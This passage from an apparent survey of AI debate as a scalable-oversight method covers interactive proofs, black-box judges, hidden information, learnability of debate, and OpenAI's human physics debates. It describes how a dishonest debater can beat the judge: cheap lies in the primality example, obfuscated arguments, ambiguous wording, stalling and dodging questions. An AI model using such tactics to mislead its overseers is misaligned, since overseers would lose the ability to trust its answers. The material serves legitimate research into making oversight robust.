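Alice escapes detection only if Bob picks a number at which her false formula agrees with the true one. Both formulas here are straight lines, so if Bob chooses from a million numbers, her chance of escaping over the two rounds is at most about two in a million. A function of 200 bits takes 200 rounds and may need polynomials of higher degree, but Bob can keep the risk small by choosing from a larger range. At the end the judge evaluates the polynomial at one point, instead of running the function on 2²⁰⁰ inputs.

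Shamir extended this from counting to formulas with many alternations of "there is" and "for every". The protocol represents "for every" by multiplying the values at 0 and 1, because a product of zeros and ones is 1 only if all of them are 1. Repeated multiplication quickly raises the polynomial's degree, so the protocol includes extra steps that keep it low.

In Condon and colleagues' definition, if Alice is right, she has a strategy that wins whatever Bob says, not just against typical coin tosses. A dishonest Bob can therefore have unlimited ability. Only the honest Bob, who has to catch Alice when she is wrong, is restricted to random moves. Since PSPACE is closed under complement, swapping the roles gives the same result for an ideal Bob and an honest Alice who tosses coins.

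A random Bob makes debates longer. An ideal Bob can refute a claim in coNP in one move, by naming a counterexample. With a random Bob, the counting method needs about one round per variable. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapses the Exponential Hierarchy*, give reasons to think that no method can reduce this to a few rounds. If a constant number of rounds were enough for all of coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that all its levels above some point would be the same. Their own theorem shows that even a number of rounds growing like a fixed power of log n would cause a similar collapse among classes with exponential time limits.

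### The harder opening move

In a debate with a fixed number of moves, the debater who moves first has the harder search problem. This follows from the definitions of the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and a two-move debate illustrates why.

Suppose each move is a string of 10 bits, so there are 1,024 possible moves. Once Alice has opened, Bob can find a winning reply, if one exists, by trying at most 1,024 strings. Alice needs an opening that no reply can beat. If she searches by trial and error, she may have to test 1,024 openings against 1,024 replies each, or about a million checks. A cap of 10,000 checks can therefore keep Alice from finding a winning opening, while Bob can still check every reply.

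Suppose both debaters in an n-move debate run in polynomial time and get instant answers to any question at level n−1 of the polynomial hierarchy. Bob can then play perfectly. He builds his reply one bit at a time, asking at each step whether some winning reply begins with the bits he has so far followed by a 0. Alice has already made her opening move, so these questions involve only the remaining n−1 moves, and the questions on his later turns involve even fewer.

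Alice can use the same help to test an opening she already has, because that question also concerns only the n−1 moves after it. Whether any winning opening begins with 0 is a level n question, which is beyond the help she has. If she could always find a winning opening when one exists, she could solve every problem at level n by finding a candidate and testing it. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to level n, which most researchers believe does not happen.

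In the circuit example, Alice has to find a small circuit that agrees with the original on every input, while Bob only has to find one input on which her circuit disagrees. If both can solve any problem in NP but nothing harder, Bob can always find the error in a wrong circuit, but Alice may fail to find a correct one. The debate then rejects every false statement and also fails to verify some true ones.

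The disadvantage falls on whoever opens the debate, whichever answer they argue for, so if Bob opens, he has the harder search. The comparison also concerns the hardest questions at each level and may not hold for a particular question. Alice may need almost no searching to find her opening, for example if she wrote the code together with an explanation of why it works, while Bob still has to search for a failing input.

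When the number of moves grows polynomially with the length of the question, as in the debates that Irving and colleagues use to reach PSPACE, complexity classes no longer distinguish Alice's task from Bob's. This is because a polynomial number of moves minus one is still polynomial. Alice may still need more time than Bob to search for her opening, but both searches need only polynomial memory.

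### Judgments from a black box

In the counting method, the judge's last step was to evaluate xy at x = 5 and y = 3, which was possible because the judge had the formula. Suppose instead that the function is "a human reviewer approves response number xy", where xy is a two-bit label with digits x and y. The reviewer can judge responses 00, 01, 10 and 11, but no response has first digit 5 and second digit 3, so the judge cannot carry out the last step.

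This is why IP = PSPACE fails when a computation can consult a black box, also called an *oracle*. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow argues that the proof depends on algebraic properties of ordinary computations that an arbitrary oracle lacks. In support, he shows that IP = PSPACE holds for certain oracles built to have these properties.

No better proof can replace the one that fails. In 1988, two years before anyone knew that IP = PSPACE, Sipser and Fortnow constructed an oracle for which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof, in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* Fortnow (1989), in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, proves a stronger version that also covers several provers who cannot talk to each other, using the statement that the oracle returns "yes" for every string of length n.

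In this example, the oracle is a reviewer and the strings are 2²⁰⁰ possible responses by an AI system. Alice claims that the reviewer would approve them all. Suppose she is right and some protocol makes the judge accept with probability at least 2/3. The judge can ask the reviewer about at most a million responses, so the chance that it asks about a given response, averaged over all of them, is at most a million divided by 2²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. At least one response therefore has at most that chance of being asked about.

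If the reviewer instead disapproves of that one response, Alice's claim becomes false, but she can keep saying what she said before. Unless the judge asks about the changed response, the conversation runs the same way. The judge therefore still accepts with probability of almost 2/3, although the limit for a false statement is 1/3. Fortnow takes the judges one at a time, using a new string length for each, to build a single oracle on which every judge fails.

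An ideal Bob can easily name the response that the reviewer would reject, and the judge then asks the reviewer about it.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1997) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that the same thing happens with probability 1 if the oracle answers each question by tossing a coin, so the result doesn't depend on a specially built oracle. A coin-tossing oracle would almost never approve all 2²⁰⁰ responses, so they instead divide strings into blocks and use the claim that the oracle approves no block in full. With 2¹⁰⁰ blocks of 100 strings each, this claim is true about 37% of the time. About equally often, it is false because the oracle approves exactly one block in full, and the judge has almost no chance of finding that block.

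The title of that paper refers to a conjecture that whatever holds for almost every random oracle also holds for ordinary computation, and IP = PSPACE is a counterexample. Human judgment isn't random, and a result about random oracles is therefore weak evidence about a source of judgments with a known structure. Fortnow's argument, however, doesn't require the reviewer to be random. It assumes only that the judge learns the reviewer's opinions by asking, and that a rare exception can't be detected from the other answers. If people's judgments are regular enough that one bad response always comes with many similar ones, a random search might find one of them.

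Replacing the human reviewer with a trained model would also make the algebraic method work again. Irving and colleagues suggest training models to predict how a human would judge, to save human time. A judge who has the weights of such a model can treat it as an ordinary computation, so IP = PSPACE applies, and a random Bob is enough in principle to settle whether the model would approve every response. If the model and the person disagree about a response, the debate would not establish whether the person would approve it.

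In *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, Russell and Sundaram (1993) compared an ideal Bob with a random one. For every oracle, an ideal Alice and an ideal Bob settle exactly the problems in PSPACE with access to that oracle, provided the PSPACE machine's queries must fit in its polynomial memory. An ideal Alice and a random Bob settle exactly the problems in IP with access to the same oracle, which for almost every random oracle is a strictly smaller class. So when judgment is a black box, a debate with a capable Bob can settle problems that a debate with a random Bob cannot.

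The theorem that a judge needs to read only a few bits of the debate also fails. Russell and Sundaram proved that for almost every random oracle, a judge who reads at most nᵏ bits, for any fixed k, misses some problems in NP even with two ideal debaters. In their example, the debated statement is that the oracle accepts some string of n²ᵏ bits. Alice can write the string down, but the judge has to read all of it to query the oracle. The same problem arises with a reviewer who can judge a document only as a whole.

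If Alice's claim is false, a random Bob has a tiny chance of finding the exception, so she is slightly less likely to win than if it were true. Chang and colleagues define a class called IPP, which is like IP but only requires the judge to accept true statements with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below it. They show that IPP = PSPACE for every oracle. Papadimitriou's kind of game therefore still works with a black box, but the gap between the two probabilities is no longer large enough for a judge to detect.

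The same limit holds if Bob is any polynomial-time program that the judge can run, with or without randomness and with access to the same oracle. The judge can then play Bob's part, so the debate settles no more than IP. Such a Bob loses debates over some statements of the form "no counterexample exists". By the same argument with the roles reversed, an Alice with this limit loses debates over some statements of the form "a witness exists", even against an ideal Bob. For example, if the reviewer would approve exactly one response out of 2²⁰⁰, Alice will almost certainly never find it, and Bob can argue just as he would if there were none.

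| Limit on one debater | Bob limited, Alice ideal | Alice limited, Bob ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | NP | coNP |
| Fixed deterministic program, known to the judge | NP | coNP |
| Random moves, ordinary computation | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Random moves, black-box judgment | Loses some "no counterexample" statements | Loses some "a witness exists" statements |

### Knowing the answer without being able to prove it

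A debater may also know which side is right but be unable to show it. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) studied provers who always know whether a statement is true, and asked whether this knowledge is enough for them to convince a judge.

A debater who can tell whether a solution exists can often find one too. Suppose Alice can tell, for any function of the kind in dispute, whether some input crashes it, but has no direct way to find that input. If a crashing input exists, she can ask herself whether one begins with 0. If so, she keeps the 0, and otherwise she takes 1. She then asks the same question about the next bit, with the earlier bits fixed. After 200 questions she has a complete 200-bit input. A version of this method works for every NP-complete problem, meaning every problem in NP that is as hard as any other in the class.

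The method requires that Alice can also answer the narrower question of whether a crashing input begins with 0. Bellare and Goldwasser proved that for some problems in NP no such method works, assuming that deterministic and nondeterministic machines can solve different problems in double-exponential time (time of the form 2 to the power c·2ⁿ). For these problems, an Alice who runs in polynomial time and gets instant answers to every "is it true?" question still cannot find witnesses, however one defines a witness for the problem.

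Alice can still fail when the proof allows randomness and interaction. Under a stronger assumption, that randomised machines cannot solve everything that nondeterministic ones can in double-exponential time, Bellare and Goldwasser found a problem in NP for which no interactive proof works with such an Alice. They call a proof *competitive* if its honest prover needs only the ability to decide the question. As in the usual definition, the judge must still resist dishonest provers with unlimited computation.

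They constructed these problems for the purpose, and both assumptions are unproven. Their candidate for a natural example comes from number theory. A number x is a *quadratic residue* modulo N if there is a number y, sharing no factor with N, such that y² and x leave the same remainder when divided by N. For instance, 4 is a residue modulo 15 because 2² = 4, but 2 is not a residue.

If Alice can recognise residues, she can prove to the judge that 2 is not a residue modulo 15. The judge secretly picks a random number, say 7, and squares it to get 4 modulo 15. The judge then tosses a coin to decide whether to send Alice 4 or 2 × 4 = 8. Because 2 is not a residue, 4 is a residue and 8 is not, so Alice can tell how the coin fell. If 2 were a residue, both messages would be residues, and she could only guess. A guesser would have about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row.

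Proving that a number is a residue seems to take more ability than proving that it isn't. Alice could show the judge a square root, but finding one for a large N appears to require factoring N. Every interactive proof of this kind that Bellare and Goldwasser knew of needs a prover who can factor, and nobody has shown that being able to recognise residues is enough to factor N. So Alice may be able to prove only that a number is not a residue, although she always knows whether it is one.

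These results apply when Alice has to convince the judge by herself. If the rules instead put the burden of proof on an ideal Bob, Alice only needs to be able to toss coins. The judge accepts her claim unless Bob proves it false through an interactive proof, in which Alice supplies the random challenges. Bob has such a proof whenever her claim is false, because every problem in NP is in PSPACE.

Bob now has to do the work instead. If the claim that some input crashes a function is false, he has to prove that no input does. According to Bellare and Goldwasser, the best known bound on what this takes is the ability to count the solutions of a formula, which is thought to be much harder than finding one. Alice has the corresponding burden when Bob is weak. She can defend the claim that a function never crashes against an ideal Bob by saying nothing, since he has no counterexample to offer, but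 against a random Bob she has to count solutions.

A cap on circuit size also restricts what a prover can establish. In *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, Arvind, Kobler and Schuler studied judges who talk only to provers in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. They showed that the problems such provers can establish are *low* for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning that instant answers to them would not add any problems to that level. No NP-complete problem can be low unless the hierarchy collapses. A polynomial-size prover therefore probably cannot prove every true statement in NP, however long it was trained.

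With black-box judgment, putting the burden of proof on Bob no longer helps Alice. Suppose she knows that the reviewer would approve one response out of 2²⁰⁰ but does not know which. Bob can argue exactly as he would if the reviewer rejected them all, and the judge would almost certainly see no difference. The same problem arises with the sides swapped. Bob might know that a code change contains a bug, perhaps because he has seen many similar changes, but be unable to say where it is. The judge cannot rely on Bob's claim, because a dishonest Bob could make the same claim about correct code.

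## Debaters limited by what they can see or have learned

A coder who has not been told which library version runs in production cannot work it out by thinking longer. A time limit rules out slow strategies, while ignorance rules out strategies that respond differently to situations the debater cannot tell apart, even if the right response to each would be easy to compute. Some kinds of ignorance let a debate settle more statements, because a liar may need information that an honest debater does not.

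### Hiding Bob's messages from Alice

In 1979 Reif studied games in which one player cannot see all of the other's moves. In the corresponding debates, the judge sees everything and Bob sees everything Alice says. In a *partial-information debate*, Alice sees only the messages Bob makes public, and in a *zero-information debate* she sees none of Bob's messages.

The effect is easiest to see with a judge that has almost no memory. Such a judge, a machine with constant memory, has the same number of internal states however long the input is. On its own it can recognise only the *regular languages*, such as the set of strings with an even number of 1s. It cannot check whether a string has as many 0s as 1s, because the running count may exceed its memory.

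*Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) collects the known results for such a judge when it tosses no coins. If the debaters see everything, the debate can settle only the regular languages, which the judge could decide without them. If Alice sees nothing, it can settle NSPACE(n), the problems that a machine allowed to guess can solve with memory proportional to the length of the question. If Bob chooses what Alice sees, it can settle E, the problems solvable in time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c.

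Suppose Alice claims that a long computation ends in "yes". She reads out successive snapshots of the computer's memory, each 1,000 symbols long. Each symbol depends only on the symbols near the same place in the previous snapshot. So if her account is false, comparing three symbols of one snapshot with three of the next would expose the error somewhere. The judge can remember six symbols but does not know which six to remember.

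When Alice reaches symbol 417 of one snapshot, Bob signals the judge to remember what comes next, and he signals again at symbol 417 of the next snapshot. If a dishonest Alice can see the first signal, she can always get symbol 417 right and put her error somewhere else, because Bob has to signal before she reads out the second snapshot. If she cannot see the signal, she cannot move the error away from it. Not seeing the signal does not hurt an honest Alice, because the correct computation is the same wherever Bob signals.

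Bob can cheat too. He might signal at symbol 417 of one snapshot and symbol 418 of the next, so that a correct step looks wrong, and the judge has too little memory to count to 417. In the protocol of Demirci and colleagues, the judge deals with this by tossing coins for every symbol it hears and remembering only whether all the tosses in a given set came up zero. If Bob signals at position j in one snapshot and k in the next, two of the sets contain 4lj + l and 4lk + l coins, where l is a constant that sets the error rate. If either set is all zeros, Alice wins. Otherwise, if a third set of 2l(j + k) coins is all zeros, the judge compares the symbols Bob marked. If none of the three sets is all zeros, the debate continues.

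When j and k are equal, the third set is the smallest, so a comparison is at least 2ˡ⁻² times as likely as an automatic win for Alice. When they differ, one of the first two sets is small enough to make Alice's automatic win at least 2ˡ⁻¹ times as likely as a comparison. With l = 10, the odds favour the right outcome by at least 256 to 1 in the first case and 512 to 1 in the second. The judge may have to wait a long time for this outcome, because long runs of zeros are rare and Alice may have to repeat her computation a number of times exponential in the length of a snapshot.

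Demirci and colleagues prove two theorems this way, for any memory bound s(n) that grows no faster than a polynomial. In both, the judge has constant memory and runs in expected time exponential in s(n). The first theorem shows that the judge can settle any problem a guessing machine can solve with memory s(n), using a totally blind Alice. The second shows that the judge can settle any problem an ordinary machine can solve in time 2ˢ⁽ⁿ⁾, using a partly blind Alice. When s(n) is proportional to log n, the second theorem covers every problem in P, and the judge needs only polynomial time.

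Partial blindness achieves more than total blindness because some of Bob's messages are moves that an honest Alice has to answer. In the second protocol, Bob announces those moves and keeps only his error signals secret.

The proofs assume that Alice's strategy involves no chance. For each fixed strategy, some Bob signals in the right place, as if he knew in advance where she would go wrong. If she tosses a coin before each snapshot to decide whether to put an error in it, no Bob can know when to signal, and Demirci and colleagues say their guarantee then fails. This is a serious restriction because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

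### What a blind debater cannot check

A few coin tosses are enough to make the judge much more powerful. In *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, Demirci and Say (2012) gave a judge with constant memory a constant number of tosses and unlimited time.

| Judge with constant memory | Alice sees everything | Alice sees nothing | Bob chooses what Alice sees |
|---|---|---|---|
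| No coins | Regular languages | NSPACE(n) | E |
| Constant number of coins | P | PSPACE | EXPTIME |

EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. Mathematicians have proved that it is larger than P, so the gain from limiting what debaters can see here does not depend on a conjecture.

Any problem in P can be turned into a game whose position consists of a few pointers to places in the question. The judge can follow only one pointer, so Alice reports what is at each one, and the judge secretly uses its coins to pick which to follow. If Alice lies about that pointer, she loses the debate.

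If Bob makes hidden moves, Alice no longer knows where the fingers are, so Bob has to report the symbols. He may lie, and Alice cannot object because she doesn't know which symbols the fingers are on. Demirci and Say prove an error bound of 63/128 for this case with eight fingers, just under the 1/2 error rate of a coin toss.

Gezer shows how to make the error arbitrarily small when both debaters can see everything. If Alice lies about a finger that the judge is not following, an honest Bob concedes the round, and the judge starts again with a newly chosen finger. Alice has to get away with a lie in every round to win. The method requires an honest debater who can recognise the other's false reports. Blinding Alice stops her from dodging Bob's questions, but it also stops her from catching his lies, and Gezer notes that the method does not carry over directly to debates with hidden moves.

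### Blinding Bob instead

In all these results, the blinded debater is Alice, who argues "yes". By the mirror argument, a debate that blinds Bob instead can settle the negations of the same statements. Every class in the table is closed under complement, so a designer can blind either debater and reach the same classes.

To blind Bob instead of Alice, though, the designer has to rewrite the rules. The debater who reads out the long computation must not see the signals, so a blind Bob has to present a computation that ends in "no" while Alice signals his errors. Blinding Bob under the original rules would ruin the protocol, because Alice would see his signals and avoid them. What Bob sees matters much less, since Demirci and colleagues point out that he does not need to hear Alice at all if she is totally blind and predictable.

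### A judge that can keep the transcript

The judge in most theories of AI debate has polynomial time and enough memory to store the whole transcript. Hiding Bob's messages from Alice then gains nothing, because he can save his secret messages for the end and send them openly. The delay doesn't affect Alice's replies, since she would not have seen those messages anyway. For example, Bob can wait until Alice has finished before pointing to symbol 417. A debate in which Alice sees only some of Bob's messages can therefore settle the problems in PSPACE, the same as one in which she sees all of them.

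Such a debate is weaker if Alice is totally blind to what Bob says. Her messages cannot depend on his, so they amount to a single message, and the debate can decide only problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like any open debate with one message from each side. Demirci and Say also list PSPACE as the class decided with a totally blind Alice and a polynomial-time judge, but this cannot be right unless the hierarchy collapses, even if the judge may toss coins.

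The judge's memory still matters when its time is limited. If the judge runs in polynomial time, has memory proportional to log n and uses no randomness, debates with full visibility can decide at most the problems in P, while debates with partial blindness can decide those in PSPACE. A person who reads a very long transcript once and remembers little of it may resemble this judge more than one with perfect recall.

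### Questioning the debaters separately

Hidden messages can help even a polynomial-time judge if each debater keeps secrets from the other. In a *refereed game*, the judge talks to Alice and Bob privately, so neither sees what the other is asked or answers. Bob can no longer wait until the end to reveal his secrets, because by then he might have learned something about Alice's answers that he wasn't supposed to know when he chose his own.

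Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, reports two results by Feige and Kilian on refereed games. With a single round, in which the judge asks each debater one question and hears one answer from each, these games settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, while an open debate of the same length settles those in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. With polynomially many rounds, refereed games settle exactly EXPTIME, while open debates settle PSPACE. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) described the cases in between, with a fixed number of turns above two, as an open question.

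In these games the debaters must be allowed to choose at random. Suppose Alice hides an error in one half of her answer and Bob, without seeing the error, picks a half for the judge to check. If Alice always uses the same half, Bob has a strategy that always finds the error, but if she tosses a coin to choose the half, he finds it half the time whatever his strategy. The definition of refereed games therefore requires a single strategy that works against every opponent, as the settled set does. This is a stronger guarantee than Demirci and colleagues give.

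Bad memory has an even larger effect than separate rooms. If Alice forgets her earlier answers, refereed games settle NEXP, the problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses of exponential length that a machine can check in exponential time. If Bob forgets his instead, they settle coNEXP, the negations of those problems, by the mirror argument. If both forget, they can settle at least everything solvable in exponential time with instant answers to NP questions, according to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015).

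Forgetting helps because a liar can't invent new answers to fit ones she has forgotten. Suppose Alice falsely claims to have a valid table with 2²⁰⁰ rows, and the judge asks for one row and later for the row below it. If she remembers the first answer, she can invent a second that fits. Otherwise, her answers can only be consistent if she had settled on the whole table beforehand. An honest Alice with unlimited computation can work out the right row again each time.

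Feigenbaum observes that no complexity class is as firmly tied to games with hidden information as PSPACE is to games where nothing is hidden. Changing the number of rounds, or which player forgets, changes which problems the game can be used to decide. A designer who relies on hiding information therefore has to get these details right.

### Evidence that does not fit into the debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a judge that can take in only a limited amount of evidence, whereas the judges discussed so far could in principle hear everything they needed. In its *feature debates*, a world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity f that depends on them. Both debaters know the whole list. They answer simultaneously, then take turns revealing N features each. The judge knows the prior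 probability of each world, updates correctly on the 2N revealed features, and calculates the expected value of f. Each debater's score is the distance from this expected value to the opponent's answer, minus the distance to the debater's own answer.

The debaters are not allowed to lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it, but they can still do well by giving a wrong answer. Suppose the first three features are fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, and f is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 1 the judge sees at most two tosses, and any two leave the sum equally likely to be odd or even. The judge's expected value stays at 1/2, so the best answer is 1/2, although both debaters know the truth is 0 or 1.

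A larger N does not help immediately. With N = 2, the judge can see four features, one more than it needs. An honest Alice reveals two of the three tosses, but Bob, who answered 1/2, uses his turns to reveal irrelevant features, so the judge never sees the third toss and Bob wins. Alice can be sure of winning only when N is 3 and she can reveal all three tosses herself. Kovařík and Carey list this kind of stalling as one aspect of real debates that their model captures.

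Alice is limited here by what she is allowed to say. More computing power would not help her, because she already knows the answer. In an ordinary debate, she could state all three tosses in one message, Bob could name one as false, and the judge would check only that one. Feature debates do not allow this, because each argument reveals a single feature.

The result also depends on whether the judge draws conclusions from what the debaters don't reveal. Suppose there are 100 inspection reports, each clean with probability 0.99 independently of the others, and f is 1 if all of them are clean. With N = 5, a debater who knows of a bad report can reveal it and bring the judge's estimate down to 0. If all 100 are clean, the debaters can show the judge at most ten, and the estimate rises only from 0.37 to 0.40. A judge could get this case right by reasoning that an able opponent would have revealed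 a bad report if there were one. Kovařík and Carey's judge doesn't do this, because it updates only on the revealed features and ignores why a debater chose to reveal them.

Drawing conclusions from an opponent's silence is safe only if the opponent has seen the evidence. If Bob has access to only 50 of the reports and one is bad, there is an even chance that he has not seen it, in which case he cannot identify it however much computation he has. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with imperfect information as a possible extension of their model, especially for questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant someone would enjoy.

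### Learning what the judge accepts

In the theorem by Irving and colleagues, the ideal debaters know the judge's procedure H, but a model at the start of training has to learn from verdicts which arguments the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for debaters with unlimited computation.

The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. In each round they receive a question, Alice proposes a yes-or-no answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The true answer is the one that perfect play before this judge would establish, and a mistake is a round in which Alice's answer differs from it. The debaters see only the verdict, not the true answer, and the verdict may be wrong if one of them argued badly.

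It is hard to say what Bob should aim for. If he wants to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, including agreeing with Alice, because she might have an unbeatable argument every time.

Lechner and colleagues give an example in which the same question comes up in all T rounds. Alice has two possible arguments. The strong one makes the judge give the true answer whatever Bob says, while the weak one lets Bob decide which answer the judge gives. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and tries a new combination only when she loses. With probability 1/4 she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob then names her answer, she wins and repeats the mistake in every round, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. If he names the opposite answer, she loses, tries something else, and makes at most 1.5 mistakes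 on average.

The remedy is to count only the losses that Bob could have avoided, which Lechner and colleagues call his *regret*. They prove that the total number of mistakes is at most Alice's regret plus Bob's, so the debaters learn if both regrets are small.

Sometimes Alice's regret cannot be small. In another example, the judge answers one special question correctly whatever anyone says. There are also infinitely many ordinary questions, for which the true answer is always "no". On each of these, one of two arguments secures a "no", while the other lets Bob get a "yes". Which argument works follows no pattern across questions.

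Debaters who cooperate to keep mistakes low make at most one, because they answer "no" to every ordinary question, whatever the verdict, and learn the answer to the special question the first time it comes up. If Alice instead wants to win, she can only guess which argument works on each new ordinary question, so no strategy can keep her worst-case regret below T/2. Her worst-case regret is no higher if she also guesses at random every time the special question comes up, so that strategy counts as optimal. Yet if the special question came up 1,000 times in a row, she would get it wrong about 500 times.

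Lechner and colleagues present this as a case in which adversarial debaters cannot learn, but it shows only that playing to minimise worst-case regret does not guarantee learning. An Alice who remembered the verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and would make at most one mistake on that question.

Cooperation works here because both debaters want Alice's answers to be true. Developers supervising AI systems cannot assume this, which is partly why they use debate. If Alice wants the judge to accept a false answer, a cooperative Bob offers no protection.

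For debaters who cooperate, Lechner and colleagues define a *debate learning dimension*, d, as the smallest number of mistakes that a pair using no randomness can guarantee not to exceed, whatever questions come up and whichever judge in the set they face. This guarantee requires every verdict to follow the judge's true standard. If k verdicts can be corrupted, then for some sets of judges any debaters make on the order of dk mistakes. A randomised strategy makes at most 16dk mistakes in expectation for every set with dimension d, so the lower bound is tight up to a constant factor.

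Suppose there are 40 possible arguments. Either the true answer is "no" and no argument convinces the judge otherwise, or it is "yes" and exactly one argument convinces the judge to say "yes", whichever debater uses it. Cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to test them all. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" during those rounds, they make 10 mistakes. Now suppose the judge may wrongly say "no" up to five times. One failure no longer rules an argument out, so the debaters have to try each argument six times. That takes 120 rounds, and they make 60 mistakes, although the judge makes at most five.

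In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k corrupted answers add about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. Debaters fare worse because a verdict tells them only about the arguments they used, so a judge who rejects a good argument a few times can hide the truth for much longer than a few corrupted answers would.

None of these mistakes comes from a shortage of computing power. The best cooperative strategy searches through all possible future debates and verdicts, which no real system could do. The same debaters would make no mistakes if they knew the judge's standard. Extra computation helps them learn more from the verdicts they have, but they still need more verdicts. An untrained debater can therefore have as much computing power as the ideal debater and still lose when arguing for the truth.

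Lechner and colleagues think that these limits matter more in practice than computational limits. They doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, and suggest that systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, succeed because they have learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. If they are right, two debaters with equal computing power may still be badly matched if one has learned more about the subject or the judge.

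## Capping both debaters equally

Developers can train both debaters from the same model, so that neither computes faster or knows more than the other. Their limits still don't cancel out in the recursive debate proposed by Irving and colleagues, where the debaters keep splitting a claim until the judge can check one piece of it. This is because Alice can sometimes tell a lie with far less work than Bob needs to find the false part.

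### A lie that is cheap to tell

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number N is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. Both debaters can quickly discover that she is wrong. If an odd number p is prime, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run this test on a 617-digit number with a few thousand multiplications, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen number of that size in a realistic time.

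Alice argues that N has no factor between 2 and √N, which would make it prime. She splits this range into two parts and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob picks the part he disputes, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left. The judge divides N by that number, and Alice wins unless it is a factor.

Alice only has to name the middle of each range. Bob knows that one of her two claims is false but can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could factor N in about 1,024 choices. If he guesses each time, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

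If N is prime, Alice can make the same claims just as easily, and Bob cannot beat her because her claims are all true. A cap that lets both debaters test for primes but not factor therefore makes this debate accept false statements without making it reject true ones.

For the same reason, the cap would defeat an honest Alice if the rules required her to prove that N has a factor by naming it. But Alice usually chooses how to argue, so she could run the fast test in front of the judge instead. Bob, however, has to attack the argument Alice chose, even if it is unrelated to how he knows she is wrong.

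Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a number of this kind in *Debate update* (2020), but they do not expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate. A judge could run the fast test alone, or an honest debater might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is no evidence for Alice. Barnes and Christiano took the problem seriously because it had come up in debates between people, where the false arguments were harder to recognise.

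### Physics debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People who understood a question debated it in place of AI systems, before judges who did not understand it. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater was honest, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

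The debaters were team members and hired contractors. At first they wrote free text, up to 350 characters at a time, for judges recruited online. These judges tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters won partly by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or changing the subject. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Each debater made two to four claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The judge had to decide only the narrow dispute in the last round.

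Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice left after the air escapes, but the water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

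To stop this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy does not know which step is under attack. If it consistently gives one meaning, the honest debater can attack the step that is false under that meaning, and if its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The team called this cross-examination, but it differs from the cross-examination in which Bob points to a single gate. Because people can't be copied, the team devised two substitutes. Debaters could go back and change earlier moves after an unexpected answer, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

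Barnes and Christiano list several smaller fixes. A debater could challenge the inference from a set of true claims to a misleading conclusion. Debaters lost some points for choosing the next dispute, which discouraged going round in circles. The team also scored the accuracy of stated probabilities instead of counting wins. If only wins counted and a claim had a 98% chance of being true, a debater who said 99.99% would beat an honest one who said 98% in 98 cases out of 100.

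### Arguments that neither debater can fault

None of these repairs helped when an argument was too long or confusing for either debater to find the mistake. In a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that the water would squirt further from one of them, using Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

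Barnes and Christiano call an argument *obfuscated* if both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither knows which step is flawed. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying. Irving and others had already raised the general problem, but the experiments showed that people could often create such arguments in ordinary language and make them hard for a judge to distinguish from honest ones.

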